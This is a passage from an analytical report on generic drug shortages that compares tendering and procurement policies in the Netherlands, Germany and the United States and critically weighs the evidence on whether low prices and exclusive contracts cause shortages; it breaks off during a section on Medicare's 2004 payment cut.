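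The most convincing evidence that the policy itself causes shortages comes from the dates when contracts change hands. Around New Year 2023, outgoing preferred products were short more often in their last weeks, and incoming ones in their first weeks. Differences between the two markets cannot easily explain this, because a medicine's patent status and number of makers don't change much overnight. Gupta's explanation is that outgoing suppliers cut production too early, to avoid being left with stock they can't sell, while new suppliers have not yet scaled up. *Drug switching in the Netherlands*, a cohort study of 20 active substances, found that patients changed products more often from January to March, and attributed this to the policy. But it also noted that shortages were not known to rise at the start of the year, and Gupta examined only one New Year.

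Changeovers would cause similar trouble even if insurers gave quality a lot of weight, because a large volume would still move from one supplier to another on a fixed date. An insurer could reduce the trouble by awarding contracts earlier and checking stocks before a new preference begins, as Gupta proposed.

Two of Gupta's case studies show why a shortage rarely has one cause. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency tightened its limits on nitrosamines, impurities that can cause cancer, and makers of the blood-pressure drug lisinopril had to reject batches they had already produced. Dutch tenders had little to do with this problem. For the gout drug allopurinol, nearly all insurers had preferred the same maker, which then had late ingredient deliveries and staff shortages. Other products made up the missing volume but had to do so for almost the whole country at once. Gupta concluded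 that the policy did not start the allopurinol shortage but left the supply chain less able to cope with it.

### A causal claim without published numbers

Harwin de Vries, an associate professor at Erasmus University's Rotterdam School of Management, has made the strongest causal claim. According to Gupta, a 2024 draft of De Vries's study, "The Bitter Pill: The Impact of Tendering on Nationwide Drug Shortages", found a relationship between the policy and shortages in parts of the market. In an interview with the broadcaster NOS, reported by Skipr, De Vries went further and said the researchers could assert a causal link with fairly high certainty.

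The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, low prices lead the winners to save on production, stock and logistics, so guaranteed sales do not protect supply. Second, makers without contracts withdraw their products, which leaves few alternatives when a winner fails to deliver. These effects are close to the adaptation and selection that the theory of misspecified objectives predicts.

The researchers say the data went back to 2020, when the policy did not yet cover the whole market. They might have been able to compare the same medicine before and after insurers began to tender it, which would be a clear improvement on Gupta's comparison. But insurers choose which medicines to add, and they may add one just as its patent expires, when prices and manufacturers are changing anyway. A convincing study would have to account for these choices and for the pandemic, which was under way in 2020.

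There is too little public information to judge whether De Vries's study does. RSM's *Health insurers' preferential policy driving generic medicines off the market* describes the research as unpublished, and no published version seems to have appeared by late 2026. The press accounts give neither an effect size nor a sponsor. The word "causal" would fit whether the policy accounts for a few per cent of shortages or half of them. The study nevertheless entered the political debate when a newspaper article on parliament's demand for rapid changes cited it in May 2024, according to RSM's *Chamber wants rapid adjustment of preferential medicine policy*.

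Gupta suggested that insurers test the policy's effect directly by suspending it for about two years on, for example, 100 low-turnover medicines and a selection of critical ones, and comparing them with a control group. If insurers picked the medicines at random, the result would be hard for either side to dismiss.

More public evidence exists on whether manufacturers leave the Dutch market. Bogin's chair told NOS that the number of medicines available in the Netherlands had halved since 2015. DutchNews (2023) reported an earlier Bogin figure, a fall in generics from 8,000 to 4,700 in five years. Both figures must count separate products, since Gupta found only 1,154 active ingredients in the entire outpatient market. Losing a sixth version of a common painkiller therefore counts as much as losing the only version of another medicine.

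Still, Carp and colleagues found that the number of makers per group had fallen to just over four in 2017, and Gupta found that the decline continued up to 2023. Since the two studies had sponsors on opposite sides, the decline is probably real. Bogin blames the policy. Makers pay yearly licence costs even for products they cannot sell, and nearly 40% of generics bring in less than €50,000 a year. Bogin's chair said that a maker without a contract can sell nothing for at least two years. That is an exaggeration unless the maker loses every insurer's tender, because insurers run separate tenders and often choose different winners. The policy is only one source of price pressure, since the state also sets maximum prices.

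### Easier terms and fewer shortages

After the severe shortages of 2023, the insurers agreed with suppliers to relax their terms. Skipr reported that prices could be adjusted during a contract, suppliers would have more chances to win one, and fines for failing to deliver would be milder. The ministry's *Werken aan het preferentiebeleid* gives the details. Prices can be adjusted for circumstances beyond the supplier's control, and the standard contract text on fines now distinguishes failures that are the supplier's fault from those that are not. Contracts last two years, but the insurers take turns, so each year they hold tenders for about half of all insured people. Each insurer sets a turnover limit below which it holds no tender.

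The milder fines may attract more bidders, but they also make it cheaper for manufacturers to fail to deliver. In 2018, Carp and colleagues had instead recommended stricter enforcement, with manufacturers bearing more of the cost of missing medicines, even though manufacturers helped pay for their work. They also wanted insurers to consider manufacturers' quality processes when choosing preferred medicines and to exclude for a year any manufacturer that had failed to deliver.

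None of the three changes awards points for reliability, although some insurers now informally consider more than price. Several check whether a supplier is gaining too large a share, and have sometimes knowingly chosen a more expensive product. In April 2025, 48.9% of the 2,375 preferred products had each been chosen by only one insurer, and about 3% by five or six. These figures, from ZN, count products, so a widely used medicine counts the same as a rarely used one.

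New shortages then fell sharply. KNMP counts a shortage when a medicine is unavailable nationwide for at least 14 days. By that definition, there were more than 2,200 new shortages in 2023, just over 1,500 in 2024 and just over 1,100 in 2025, according to Ministerie van VWS's *Geneesmiddelenbeleid* (2026), a letter from the minister to parliament.

The fall in shortages is poor evidence that the new terms worked, because most of the terms took effect only on 1 January 2025. Shortages had already fallen by nearly 30% in 2024, and they fell by about the same proportion in 2025. Some manufacturers may have reacted to the announcement of the terms before they took effect. The alternating tenders take three years to introduce fully, so they can have contributed little so far.

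The fall in shortages is also hard to explain if the policy was their main cause. By the ministry's count, the number of insurers with such a policy rose from three in 2022 to six in 2025, yet new shortages halved between 2023 and 2025. However, having more insurers hold separate tenders may have spread contracts over more suppliers. The earlier rise in shortages was also too fast for the policy to explain well. The share of volume with a shortage report nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, by Gupta's measure, while the policy's coverage grew by only nine percentage points in five years. Something else must have driven much of the rise, and shortages would have fallen anyway as it passed.

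Larger stocks are another explanation. The consultancy SiRM found the biggest improvement in 2025 among medicines for which wholesalers had built up extra stock, including antibiotics and the asthma drug salbutamol, for which the government had paid a subsidy. BG Pharma, the wholesalers' association, whose members receive such subsidies, commissioned the study. But the study compares medicines with and without the extra stock, so its finding does not depend only on the national trend. The government has since paid wholesalers to hold three or four more weeks of many cheap critical medicines.

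Since 2024, the government has also let makers of low-turnover medicines request a 15% increase in their legal maximum price. Because these increases overlapped with the extra stocks and the new contract terms, and nobody has separated their effects, they don't show whether higher prices alone restore reliability.

Counts of affected patients are even less helpful. KNMP put the number at over 2.5 million in 2024, according to DutchNews' *Health insurers' deals continue to hit Dutch drug stocks* (2025). The minister's letter, also citing KNMP, reports a decline to about 3.5 million in 2025. Both can be right only if KNMP changed how it counts. Skipr's *2,9 miljoen mensen kregen niet-preferent geneesmiddel door logistieke problemen* (2026) reports that 2.9 million people received a non-preferred product at least once in 2025 because of supply problems. Most of them presumably still got the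 right active ingredient.

### The dispute in late 2026

Early in 2026, LEF, a group of community pharmacists, asked pharmacies to log their supply problems for a week. In its study with the SIR institute, 56.7% of the shortages concerned groups of medicines under the policy. Hermans replied that this was not evidence about the cause, because the policy covers 86% of the market. LEF counted reports, while the 86% is a share of daily doses, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether the policy causes or prevents shortages. Hermans also cited KNMP's finding that pharmacies have an alternative in 99% of supply problems, counting other pack sizes, other brands and imports.

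In July 2026 the ministry, pharmacists, care organisations and the pharmaceutical industry signed a work agenda with eleven agreements on shortages. They promised faster decisions on reimbursing alternatives when a preferred product runs out, according to Skipr's *Nieuwe afspraken moeten medicijntekort beter opvangen* (2026). Pharmacists would also get limited powers to replace a missing medicine with a different treatment.

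This did not satisfy LEF or VJA, the association of young pharmacists. In November they started a petition demanding that insurers reimburse at least three brands of each medicine, each with 20% of the market (Zuil, 2026, *Apothekers starten petitie tegen inkoopbeleid medicijnen zorgverzekeraars*). The Dutch consumers' association supports the petition. ZN called the idea that the policy causes shortages a stubborn misunderstanding, according to Zuil's follow-up article *ZN* (2026). It said that when a preferred medicine is short nationwide, insurers suspend the preference and any brand may replace it. That works only if another maker still has a licence and enough stock, and the pharmacists doubt this.

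The campaign also claims that insurers forbid pharmacists to hand out another brand even when it is in stock. ZN calls this false, and the fact that 2.9 million people received another brand in 2025 supports its position. However, Hermans had acknowledged in March that insurers differ in how they judge these situations and that pharmacists cannot always be sure of being paid.

On 25 November the European Parliament adopted new rules that should help reduce shortages, but VJA said more was needed (EenVandaag, *Door aanhoudend medicijntekort kan Jolke vaak niet aan medicijnen voor dochter (14)*, 2026).

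The government had never evaluated the policy's costs and benefits before parliament asked for an independent evaluation in April 2025. An outside consultancy is testing hypotheses about the policy's effects and weighing its savings against drawbacks such as extra work for pharmacists. Much of the data is confidential and belongs to companies and insurers, so the ministry made access a condition for the study. Hermans expected to send parliament the results at the end of 2026 and declined to consider reimbursing several brands within a price range before then. Pharmacists say reimbursing several brands would make supply more secure without costing more, but Hermans wants better evidence because wider reimbursement usually raises spending.

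## Germany: rebate contracts and the 2023 law against shortages

German health insurers buy generics much as Dutch ones do, but in 2023 the German parliament made them consider more than price. For antibiotics, insurers must now try to include a maker whose active ingredient comes from Europe. The winner of any new contract must keep six months' stock. Parliament also banned rebate contracts for many children's medicines. Manufacturers and insurers have since evaluated the law and disagree about whether it worked and how much it cost.

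### How a rebate contract steers the pharmacy

An insurer asks the makers of an off-patent medicine for bids and awards a rebate contract, typically for two years, to the cheapest bidder or up to three of the cheapest. Pharmacists must then give that insurer's patients a winner's product, unless the doctor has ruled out substitution on the prescription. Each winner pays the insurer a rebate and gets what Katzenberger, Diel and colleagues (2025), in *Lieferklima-Report 2025*, call an indirect sales guarantee. They work for Techniker Krankenkasse (TK), a large insurer that buys this way.

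A Dutch insurer gets a similar result by refusing to pay for other brands. In Germany, doctors, pharmacists and patients used to choose among generics, but insurers now do so through a few far-reaching decisions, according to *Effects of Rebate Contract Tenders on the Generic Pharmaceutical Industry in Germany*, a project by the economic research institute ZEW. Parliament widened the insurers' power to sign rebate contracts in 2007, after years of steep growth in drug spending, according to AOK (2026), a large German insurer.

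Pro Generika, the German association of generic makers, estimated that the contracts saved €3.6 billion in 2015 and €4.0 billion in 2017, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology. By 2025 the rebates had reached €6.7 billion, according to Pro Generika's *Generika in Zahlen Kalenderjahr 2025* (2026). The association assumes that 83% of this, or about €5.6 billion, came from generics. On that assumption, generics made up 80.6% of the daily doses that statutory insurers paid for outside hospitals, but only 5.9% of the spending. Pro Generika uses such figures to argue that its members earn too little, though an insurer could also use them to defend the contracts.

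### Suppliers and ingredient plants

IGES, a health research firm, found in 2017 that the antibiotics market had become significantly more concentrated between 2007 and 2015, particularly for drugs under rebate contracts. A year later, however, the AOK's own research institute suggested that the generics market as a whole had become less concentrated since 2006.

Both findings could be right, since antibiotics are only a small part of the generics market. A rebate contract is also meant to move patients to one product or a few, so some concentration among contract products is intended. This concentration weakens supply if the companies that lose the contract drop the medicine, and neither finding shows that they did. The number of companies selling a tablet also doesn't show how many plants make its active ingredient.

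Ingredient production has moved toward Asia. Asian plants made the ingredient for about 30% of German marketing authorizations in 2000 and over 60% in 2020, according to the government's bill for the 2023 law (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Bekämpfung von Lieferengpässen bei patentfreien Arzneimitteln*, 2023). Katzenberger and colleagues reply that Asia already had more ingredient makers than Europe in 2004, before rebate contracts were common. So the contracts can't have started the move, though they may have sped it up. The figures for 2000 and 2020 alone aren't enough to tell whether they did, and Asian ingredient makers also supply many countries that have no German-style contracts.

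TK also denies that the contracts fuel shortages, because most shortages occur among products without a contract. This is weaker evidence than it sounds if each product counts equally. Suppose ten companies sell a medicine and one has the contract. If the contract product has a 10% chance of running short and each of the others has a 5% chance, about 82% of shortages will be among the other nine products, even though the contract product is twice as likely to run short. Some of the others may also run short because they lost the contract.

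### Competition and shortages

In *On the drivers of drug shortages*, Francas, Mohr and Hoberg (2023) analysed 425 shortages reported to the German medicines agency, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), between May 2017 and April 2019. They added data on each substance's market, production and regulation, then used regression models to estimate which characteristics went with a higher likelihood of shortage. The models included logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, and negative binomial regression, which suits counts. Market concentration, patent status, manufacturing process and dosage form were all significantly associated with the odds of a shortage.

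*Drug shortages*, a summary from Kühne Logistics University, where Hoberg works, reports that patented medicines ran short less often than off-patent ones, while injectables and medicines with variable demand ran short more often. In Hoberg's explanation, which resembles the theory of misspecified objectives, competition forces companies to become more efficient. This leaves them with less spare capacity and safety stock, so smaller disruptions can cause a shortage. The summary adds that having several competitors can also spread the risk.

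The patent result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because patented and off-patent medicines differ in many other ways, as the Dutch figures showed. Reporting rules also bias the data, because from 2017 makers had to report shortages only of prescription medicines for hospitals, which use many injectables. The researchers used information on reporting duties, which should reduce this bias.

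A project funded by the German Research Foundation (Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft) came closer to testing a cause. According to its final report, *Causes and consequences of drug shortages* (2024), between 1% and 2% of the market was in shortage at any time from 2018 to 2021. The researchers compared shortages just before and just after the start of the pandemic. They assumed that other influences change gradually, so that a sudden jump could be attributed to the pandemic. Shortages temporarily doubled, particularly in markets with relatively strong competition and production sites more than 1,700 km away on average.

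We would expect this if competition had used up the slack in these supply chains. But the project measured competition, which is broader than tendering, and medicines facing strong competition differ from others in many ways. The start of the pandemic also brought other changes, including jumps in demand, so the doubling doesn't measure the effect of broken supply chains alone.

The project also estimated what a supply failure can cost. In 2018 regulators recalled many batches of the blood-pressure drug valsartan because of contamination. Afterwards, drug costs were about 3% higher than expected from the comparison group, and patients used more outpatient services. An insurer that compares bids only on price per pack would miss these costs, although it pays many of them itself.

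### Piperacillin-tazobactam and tamoxifen

In October 2016, an explosion at a Chinese plant caused a worldwide shortage of piperacillin-tazobactam, an injectable antibiotic that hospitals use as a last resort. The plant was one of the few sources of the drug's ingredients. Pharmaceutical Technology attributed the shortage to dependence on low-cost producers, which it traced to pressure on generic prices. That is plausible, but rebate contracts can't have directly caused the shortage in Germany, because they govern what community pharmacies dispense, and piperacillin-tazobactam is a hospital medicine. Changing Germany's award rules alone would also have done little to prevent the shortage, since buyers worldwide depended on the same plant.

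Tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug that patients take as tablets at home, falls under the rebate contracts. Its shortage helped bring about the 2023 law. The health ministry's first draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Bekämpfung von Lieferengpässen bei patentfreien Arzneimitteln*, lists it among the shortages that BfArM's advisory board had judged relevant to patient care. Two years after the law took effect, manufacturers complained that they still had no incentive to produce more tamoxifen, according to Pro Generika's *Zwei Jahre ALBVVG*. In January 2026 the insurer Barmer put the drug out to tender again.

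### The 2023 law

Shortages in the winter of 2022–23 prompted the law. Respiratory infections surged after pandemic restrictions ended, and parents could not find fever syrups or antibiotics for their children. But the government treated the shortages as a structural problem and blamed the concentration of production in a few distant plants. The law, known as the ALBVVG, took effect on 27 July 2023.

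### An antibiotic award for European ingredients

The law's first main clause requires an insurer that tenders an antibiotic to reserve at least one award for a company whose ingredient comes mainly from the EU or the wider European Economic Area. BfArM can extend this rule to other critical medicines. If no company makes a valid offer, the reserved award stays empty.

In a tender that TK led for six insurers in 2024, each of 14 antibiotic products had an "EU" lot with one winner and a "world" lot with up to two. Here are some of the results from the award list that Techniker Krankenkasse published:

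| Product (tablets or capsules) | "EU" lot | "World" lot |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | Hexal/1 A Pharma | Micro Labs and Puren |
| Cefaclor | Aliud/Stadapharm | Basics; second place empty |
| Phenoxymethylpenicillin | Aliud/Stadapharm | No valid bid |
| Ciprofloxacin | No valid bid | Hexal/1 A Pharma and HEC Pharm |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | No valid bid | Teva/ratiopharm; second place empty |

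Amoxicillin shows how the clause is supposed to work. Hexal's group competed only with other bidders using European ingredients, so it could win without matching the costs of an Asian ingredient plant. If shipments from Asia stopped, one of the three contract holders should still be able to deliver. But price still decides the winner within each lot, and bidders get no credit for a second plant or a better delivery record.

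Nine of the 14 products got a European winner. PTA in Love's *Ersatzkassen-Rabattvertrag*, from a news site for pharmacy staff, quotes TK's deputy head, Thomas Ballast, as saying that far from every lot had attracted an offer with a European ingredient. Only five products had winners for all three places. Six had two winners and three had one, even though the tender was designed to avoid having a single winner.

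The insurers awarded contracts in three groups, which could have spread the volume over more companies, but the same companies won in all three groups for 13 of the 14 products. All six insurers' amoxicillin patients therefore depend on the same three suppliers. The rules for the world lot also allow its two winners to buy their ingredient from the same plant.

In 2026 Barmer awarded contracts for 28 substances and combinations, again with a European and a world lot for each, but 25 of the 56 lots stayed empty, according to Apotheke Adhoc's *Barmer*. Barmer found a European partner for only 8 of the 28 products, or 29%, compared with 64% in TK's 2024 tender. The lists of medicines differ, so the lower share may reflect Barmer's list more than a decline in European production. For amoxicillin, the same three suppliers won again.

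Companies without a European ingredient source can't quickly acquire one to win a tender lot. Barmer's contracts start in July 2027 and last two years, a short time to recover the cost of a plant. Pro Generika reports that nobody has built a new antibiotics plant in Europe since the law took effect, and that two have closed. Judging the law by the lack of new plants by 2025 is harsh, because the first antibiotic tender under the new rules was only in May 2024. The closures are more worrying, since keeping an existing plant open should have been easier than building a new one.

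Pro Generika also reports that makers could not prove a European ingredient source for four of the ten most-used antibiotics: cefuroxime, clarithromycin, clindamycin and phenoxymethylpenicillin. TK's award list is consistent with this for cefuroxime, at least, but contradicts it for phenoxymethylpenicillin, which had a European winner for all six insurers. Pro Generika may have used different tenders or a different period.

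### Six months' stock

The companies that win a new rebate contract must together keep enough of the medicine in the EU to cover six months' average demand under the contract. Unlike the European lot, this requirement applies to every winner, so complying doesn't put a bidder at a disadvantage. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, parliament raised the minimum for one attribute, stock, but bidders still compete on price alone.

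A minimum stock requirement only helps if someone checks that suppliers meet it. In summer 2025, TK's staff visited the warehouses of six contract partners and found that the companies met about 80% of the requirement, with large differences between them. The sample is small, but TK has little reason to exaggerate failures by suppliers it chose. TK's head of pharmaceuticals, Tim Steimle, complains that insurers lack the information and powers to monitor stocks and punish shortfalls.

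A maker with €1 million in yearly sales under a contract needs about €500,000 of stock, valued at selling prices. If financing and storing it costs 6% of that value a year, the full reserve costs roughly €30,000, or 3% of sales. A competitor that expects no checks can leave out that 3% and win on price. Weak enforcement would then favour the companies that hold the least stock, which is the problem the clause was meant to solve.

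There is also a gap at the end of the contract, because the maker may run its reserve down during the last six months so that it isn't left with packs it can no longer sell. In the Netherlands, shortages were more common around the time one supplier replaced another. The German reserve may be smallest at that point, unless the incoming supplier has already built up its own.

Even so, the German government told parliament in *Arzneimittellieferengpässe* (Bundesregierung, 2025) that, after an adjustment period, market data suggested manufacturers were complying and the supply chain held more stock. The national association of statutory insurers, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), also calls the stock and delivery duties effective, though its summary gives no figures. The publicly funded research project provides some independent support, because it found that medicines with compulsory stocks in Switzerland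 were less prone to shortages before and during the pandemic. However, the Swiss government selects these medicines deliberately, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

As the theory of misspecified objectives predicts, stocks grew once the law required them, while ingredient production stayed where it was. But the law also called for European ingredients, mostly without success, so writing an attribute into the rules isn't enough to secure it. A company with spare capacity can build up a reserve within months, whereas a new ingredient source takes much longer to set up and may cost more than a contract brings in.

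The government seems to have expected the six-month reserve to cost almost nothing. Its bill put the cost to industry at a one-off €250,000, which can hardly include the goods themselves. The same bill put the cost to hospitals of holding two extra weeks of injectables for intensive care at about €43 million. It included no estimate of how much manufacturers would raise their bids to pay for the reserve.

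### Price relief for children's medicines

For medicines on BfArM's list of those children need, parliament banned rebate contracts, abolished the reference prices that cap what insurers pay, and let makers raise their prices once by up to 50%. The government expected these measures to cost insurers about €135 million a year.

The rules on children's medicines are the only part of the law that both manufacturers and the government describe as a success. IGES, which evaluated the law for Pro Generika in 2025, found that the number of shortages of these medicines had fallen. In May 2025, the government also reported a significant improvement, citing BfArM data. Pro Generika (2026) argues that the law worked only for children's medicines because they were the only ones for which parliament both banned rebate contracts and raised prices substantially.

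The association's argument has some support, since medicines whose prices rose recovered more than others, as expected if low prices cause shortages. But the infection wave had hit children's medicines especially hard, so they also had further to recover when it ended. An evaluation would need to compare them with medicines that had a similar surge in demand but no price increase.

Parliament also removed the tender when it raised prices, so it is hard to tell whether thin margins or the award rule was the main problem. IGES found that hardly any new makers had entered the market, and that 60% of the ingredients in children's medicines each came from a single group of companies. Higher prices thus seem to have come with fewer shortages but not with more backup suppliers. This is roughly what the theory predicts when a higher price isn't tied to reliability, although two years may be too short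 for new makers to arrive.

Insurers object that the ban on contracts also removed the duty to hold stock, which applies only to contract products. So many antibiotic syrups for children, the medicines that prompted the law, have no six-month reserve. TK proposes supply contracts without compulsory rebates for these medicines. The manufacturer would promise to stock and deliver its product nationwide, pharmacists would favour that product, and the insurer could penalise the manufacturer for breaking its promise.

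Hoberg raises a different objection to higher prices: "All that this strategy does is to redistribute the problem." If manufacturers respond to better German prices by sending packs they would otherwise have sold elsewhere in Europe, Germany gets more syrup at the expense of other countries. None of the German evaluations tested whether this happened. Hoberg would rather pay companies for specific measures that make their supply more resilient.

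### Early warning

The law's last main clause required BfArM to build a system that detects impending shortages. The system is supposed to combine data from several sources automatically instead of waiting for drug makers to report. This could be especially useful in Germany, because Francas and colleagues found that many makers reported shortages only six to eight weeks after the shortages had reached the market.

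The warning system's progress is unclear. The government said in May 2025 that the basic data platform was available and that a working first version would follow by the end of the year. In March 2026, GKV-Spitzenverband told parliament that the system was still not in place. The government and GKV-Spitzenverband may mean different things by a working system, since a platform can collect data before it produces reliable warnings. BfArM already used production and stock data for the coming six months to monitor children's antibiotics.

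A warning system could give pharmacists and regulators time to find a substitute, and it might eventually give insurers a record of which suppliers fail to deliver, but even a good one wouldn't change who wins a tender.

### Two evaluations, two bills

The manufacturers and the insurers disagree most sharply about how much the law has cost. According to IGES, it was supposed to cost insurers over €600 million a year, but by mid-2025 at most €27 million could clearly be traced to it. GKV-Spitzenverband says the additional spending has already reached hundreds of millions of euros and sees no demonstrable benefit to supply.

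Part of the gap probably comes from what each side counts. IGES included only costs clearly attributable to the law, while the insurers' total includes changes to reference prices and to the discounts that manufacturers must grant by law. The insurers' summary doesn't break down the total, so readers can't check how much of it would have arisen without the law. Each figure also suits its sponsor, since manufacturers can cite a low cost to argue that parliament has barely tried higher prices, while insurers can cite a high one to argue that it has tried them and failed.

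If IGES is right, the figure also complicates the manufacturers' account, because either the supply of children's medicines recovered at very little expense or much of the recovery had nothing to do with higher prices. GKV-Spitzenverband says that companies hardly use their new freedom to raise prices, which makes it hard to conclude that higher prices don't work.

The two sides also describe the overall supply differently. IGES found that the total number of medicines in shortage had fallen only minimally, while shortages had increased among medicines that BfArM classes as critical or especially relevant to supply. Antibiotic shortages had also fallen only slightly, and shortages of cancer drugs for outpatients had risen. TK said the situation had clearly eased and called supply stable. It noted that BfArM's advisory board agreed about the 2025–26 winter, but Steimle sits on that board as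 one of the insurers' representatives.

Other groups agree with the manufacturers on this. Zi, the research institute of Germany's office-based doctors, examined prescriptions from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that the law had no lasting effect and that shortages had affected more than three million insured people, according to PTA in Love's *Lieferengpässe*. Zi later found that manufacturers filed more than 1,500 shortage notices in 2025 and that BfArM listed almost 550 shortages at the start of 2026, according to PTA in Love's *Mehr als 1.500 Lieferengpassmeldungen*. ABDA, the pharmacists' association, also sees no noticeable improvement and estimates in *Management von Lieferengpässen* (2026) that the average pharmacy spends more than 20 hours a week dealing with shortages.

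These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Germany has roughly 75 million people in statutory insurance, so three million is about 4% of them. It is fair for TK to say that shortages affect a small share of patients and that pharmacists usually solve the problem quickly, and for pharmacists to say that solving it takes up much of their week. Counting notices can't settle the dispute, because shortages differ so much in seriousness.

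GKV-Spitzenverband, the insurers' association, carried out an evaluation required by the law of how insurers had put the new rules into practice. BfArM, which has no financial stake in the rebates, also had to report by the end of 2025 on how the law had affected supply. The new rebate-contract rules, which changed the tenders, will be the last part of the law to be officially evaluated, as the government's bill scheduled their evaluation for the end of 2028.

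In June 2026 Pro Generika called for a ban on exclusive rebate contracts for critical generics, modelled on the treatment of biosimilars, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *Keine Exklusiv-Rabattverträge für Krebsmedikamente & Co*. Insurers were meanwhile fighting a plan to postpone exclusive contracts for biological medicines by two years. Ulrike Elsner, who heads the association of substitute funds to which TK and Barmer belong, warned that the delay would cost insurers billions in potential savings and called it another gift to the pharmaceutical industry, as Apotheke Adhoc's *Kassen wollen Biologika-Milliarden* reports.

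## The United States: hospital generics whose reliability buyers cannot see

Dutch and German insurers steer most of their patients to one or a few tender winners, so it is hard to tell whether shortages there come from low prices or from dependence on the winners. American hospitals help to separate these causes because they have no national tender, and a supplier that loses one contract can still sell to other hospitals. Yet cheap injectable medicines run short there for years. McGovern (2026) reports in *Why 5 Injectable Drugs Have Been in Shortage* that five of them, including epinephrine and lidocaine, have been in shortage for more than a decade.

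### How American hospitals buy

Most hospitals belong to a group purchasing organization (GPO), which negotiates prices with manufacturers for its members. Three GPOs, Vizient (37%), Premier (28%) and HealthTrust (15%), cover about 80% of hospital beds. A hospital usually orders through a wholesaler at the GPO's price, but it can buy outside the contract if it finds a better offer. These figures come from Senate testimony by Marta Wosińska, an economist at the Brookings Institution, which Brookings published in adapted form as *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026).

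Insurers usually pay a hospital a fixed sum for an inpatient's stay, based on the diagnosis. The sum doesn't depend on which manufacturer's version of a drug the hospital uses, so the hospital keeps whatever it saves by choosing the cheapest.

Manufacturers also compete on price for GPO contracts, so the US differs from Europe only in degree. But a GPO contract doesn't guarantee sales volume, because members may buy elsewhere. Many contracts also require the manufacturer to match a competitor's lower price. A manufacturer that needs months to obtain ingredients and fill vials therefore has to guess how much it will sell.

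American supply is still very concentrated. One plant makes 60% of one-litre saline bags, and single plants make half of the injectable morphine and half of the cancer drug carboplatin, according to Wosińska's Brookings testimony. Large plants are cheaper per vial, and starting sterile production is expensive. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *6 new drugs in shortage* that nearly half of the new shortages in the first half of 2026 involved medicines with only one manufacturer. A country can thus come to depend on one plant without holding a single-winner tender, so banning such tenders would not be enough to prevent it.

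### Which medicines run short

ASHP, the pharmacists' society, counted a record 323 active drug shortages in early 2024. The number fell to 216 by the end of 2025, and that year had 89 new shortages, the fewest since 2006, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New drug shortages hit 20-year low*. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reported that active shortages then rose to 227 in the second quarter of 2026.

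US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, uses the FDA's shorter list. It counted 75 drugs in shortage in 2025, 71% of them sterile injectables, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*. The average shortage had lasted 5.3 years, up from 4.3 a year earlier. This increase mostly reflects old shortages continuing rather than a sharp deterioration. Only four of the shortages were new, and when few begin, the average age rises by nearly a year every year.

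The medicines on the list are cheap. Generic injectables in shortage cost $20 on average, compared with $169 for other generic injectables. A few expensive products can distort such averages, but the consultancy IQVIA also found shortages to be more common among cheaper drugs, affecting 11% of those priced below $1 and 1% of those priced at $500 or more.

Low prices can't be the whole explanation, because tablets face at least as much price pressure and run short less often. Wosińska attributes this to tablets being easier to make. More companies produce them, and a factory can switch a tablet line to another product fairly quickly. Cancer drugs and injectable antibiotics often need their own production lines.

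A drug's appearance on a shortage list does not always mean that hospitals went without it. *Drug Supply Shortages* (Lyons, 2026) describes a study of US reports of supply disruptions from 2017 to 2021. Purchases fell by at least a third within six months after 13.7% of the reports, compared with 4.1% for similar drugs with no report. Most reported disruptions therefore caused no steep fall in national purchases, although a smaller fall could still hurt some patients.

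### Why the price does not rise

In most markets a shortage pushes up the price, which gives manufacturers a reason to produce more. Conti and Wosińska (2025), in *The Economics of Generic Drug Shortages*, argue that this fails to happen with generics because regulation and contracts keep prices from adjusting, buyers lack information about the product, and the people who choose a supplier don't bear the full consequences of a bad choice.

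Wosińska's testimony describes the obstacles to raising prices. Hospital contracts can fix a price for one to three years. Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, makes manufacturers pay back price increases above inflation. The federal 340B discount scheme, which about half of hospitals use, ties its prices for outpatient drugs to Medicaid's. A manufacturer that raised its price to pay for a second production line would have to give up much of the increase on Medicaid and 340B sales.

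Even if prices could rise freely during a shortage, supply wouldn't increase immediately. Raising output takes weeks on a line already equipped for the drug, and a new plant can take three to five years or more. The main benefit would come before a shortage, because manufacturers would have a reason to keep spare capacity that they could use profitably when a competitor fails.

### Why nobody pays for a reliable maker

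A hospital that wanted to pay more for reliability would struggle to find out who offers it. The label may name the company a drug was made for but not the company that made it. Manufacturers can treat plant locations and outsourcing arrangements as trade secrets, and even the FDA sometimes can't tell which plant made a product.

Hospitals also have little reason to investigate a supplier's reliability. Wosińska, citing HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, told senators that shortages add only about $60,000 a year to costs per hospital. Across roughly 6,000 hospitals, that is about $360 million a year, but few hospitals would reorganize their purchasing for $60,000. A GPO has even less reason, since it earns money only when hospitals use its contracts, and a more expensive, more reliable supplier would drive some hospitals away.

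Better information would change little if the second problem is the larger one. In *Responses to Questions for the Record for Dr. Wosińska* (2025), her written answers to the same Senate committee, Wosińska argues that a hospital can keep buying the cheapest product and place large orders at the first sign of trouble. This protects well-staffed hospitals, but the rush of orders makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

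Regulation sets a minimum standard for quality, but the FDA tends to be flexible when a maker with half the market breaks manufacturing rules, because closing it would cause a shortage, and manufacturers know this. The theorem on omitted attributes predicts that price competition pushes quality down to its minimum. For a dominant plant, that minimum may be whatever the FDA will tolerate, which can be lower than what the law requires.

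### A test of price: Medicare's payment cut

Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, pays doctors and clinics for the drugs they inject. Until 2003 it paid 95% of a list price that could be far above what doctors paid. The chemotherapy drug Vincasar, for example, had a list price of $740, but doctors bought it for $7.50. Congress cut the rate to 85% of the list price for 2004. Since 2005 Medicare has paid 106% of the average price at which manufacturers sold the drug two quarters earlier. The median payment for generic sterile injectables fell by about half.

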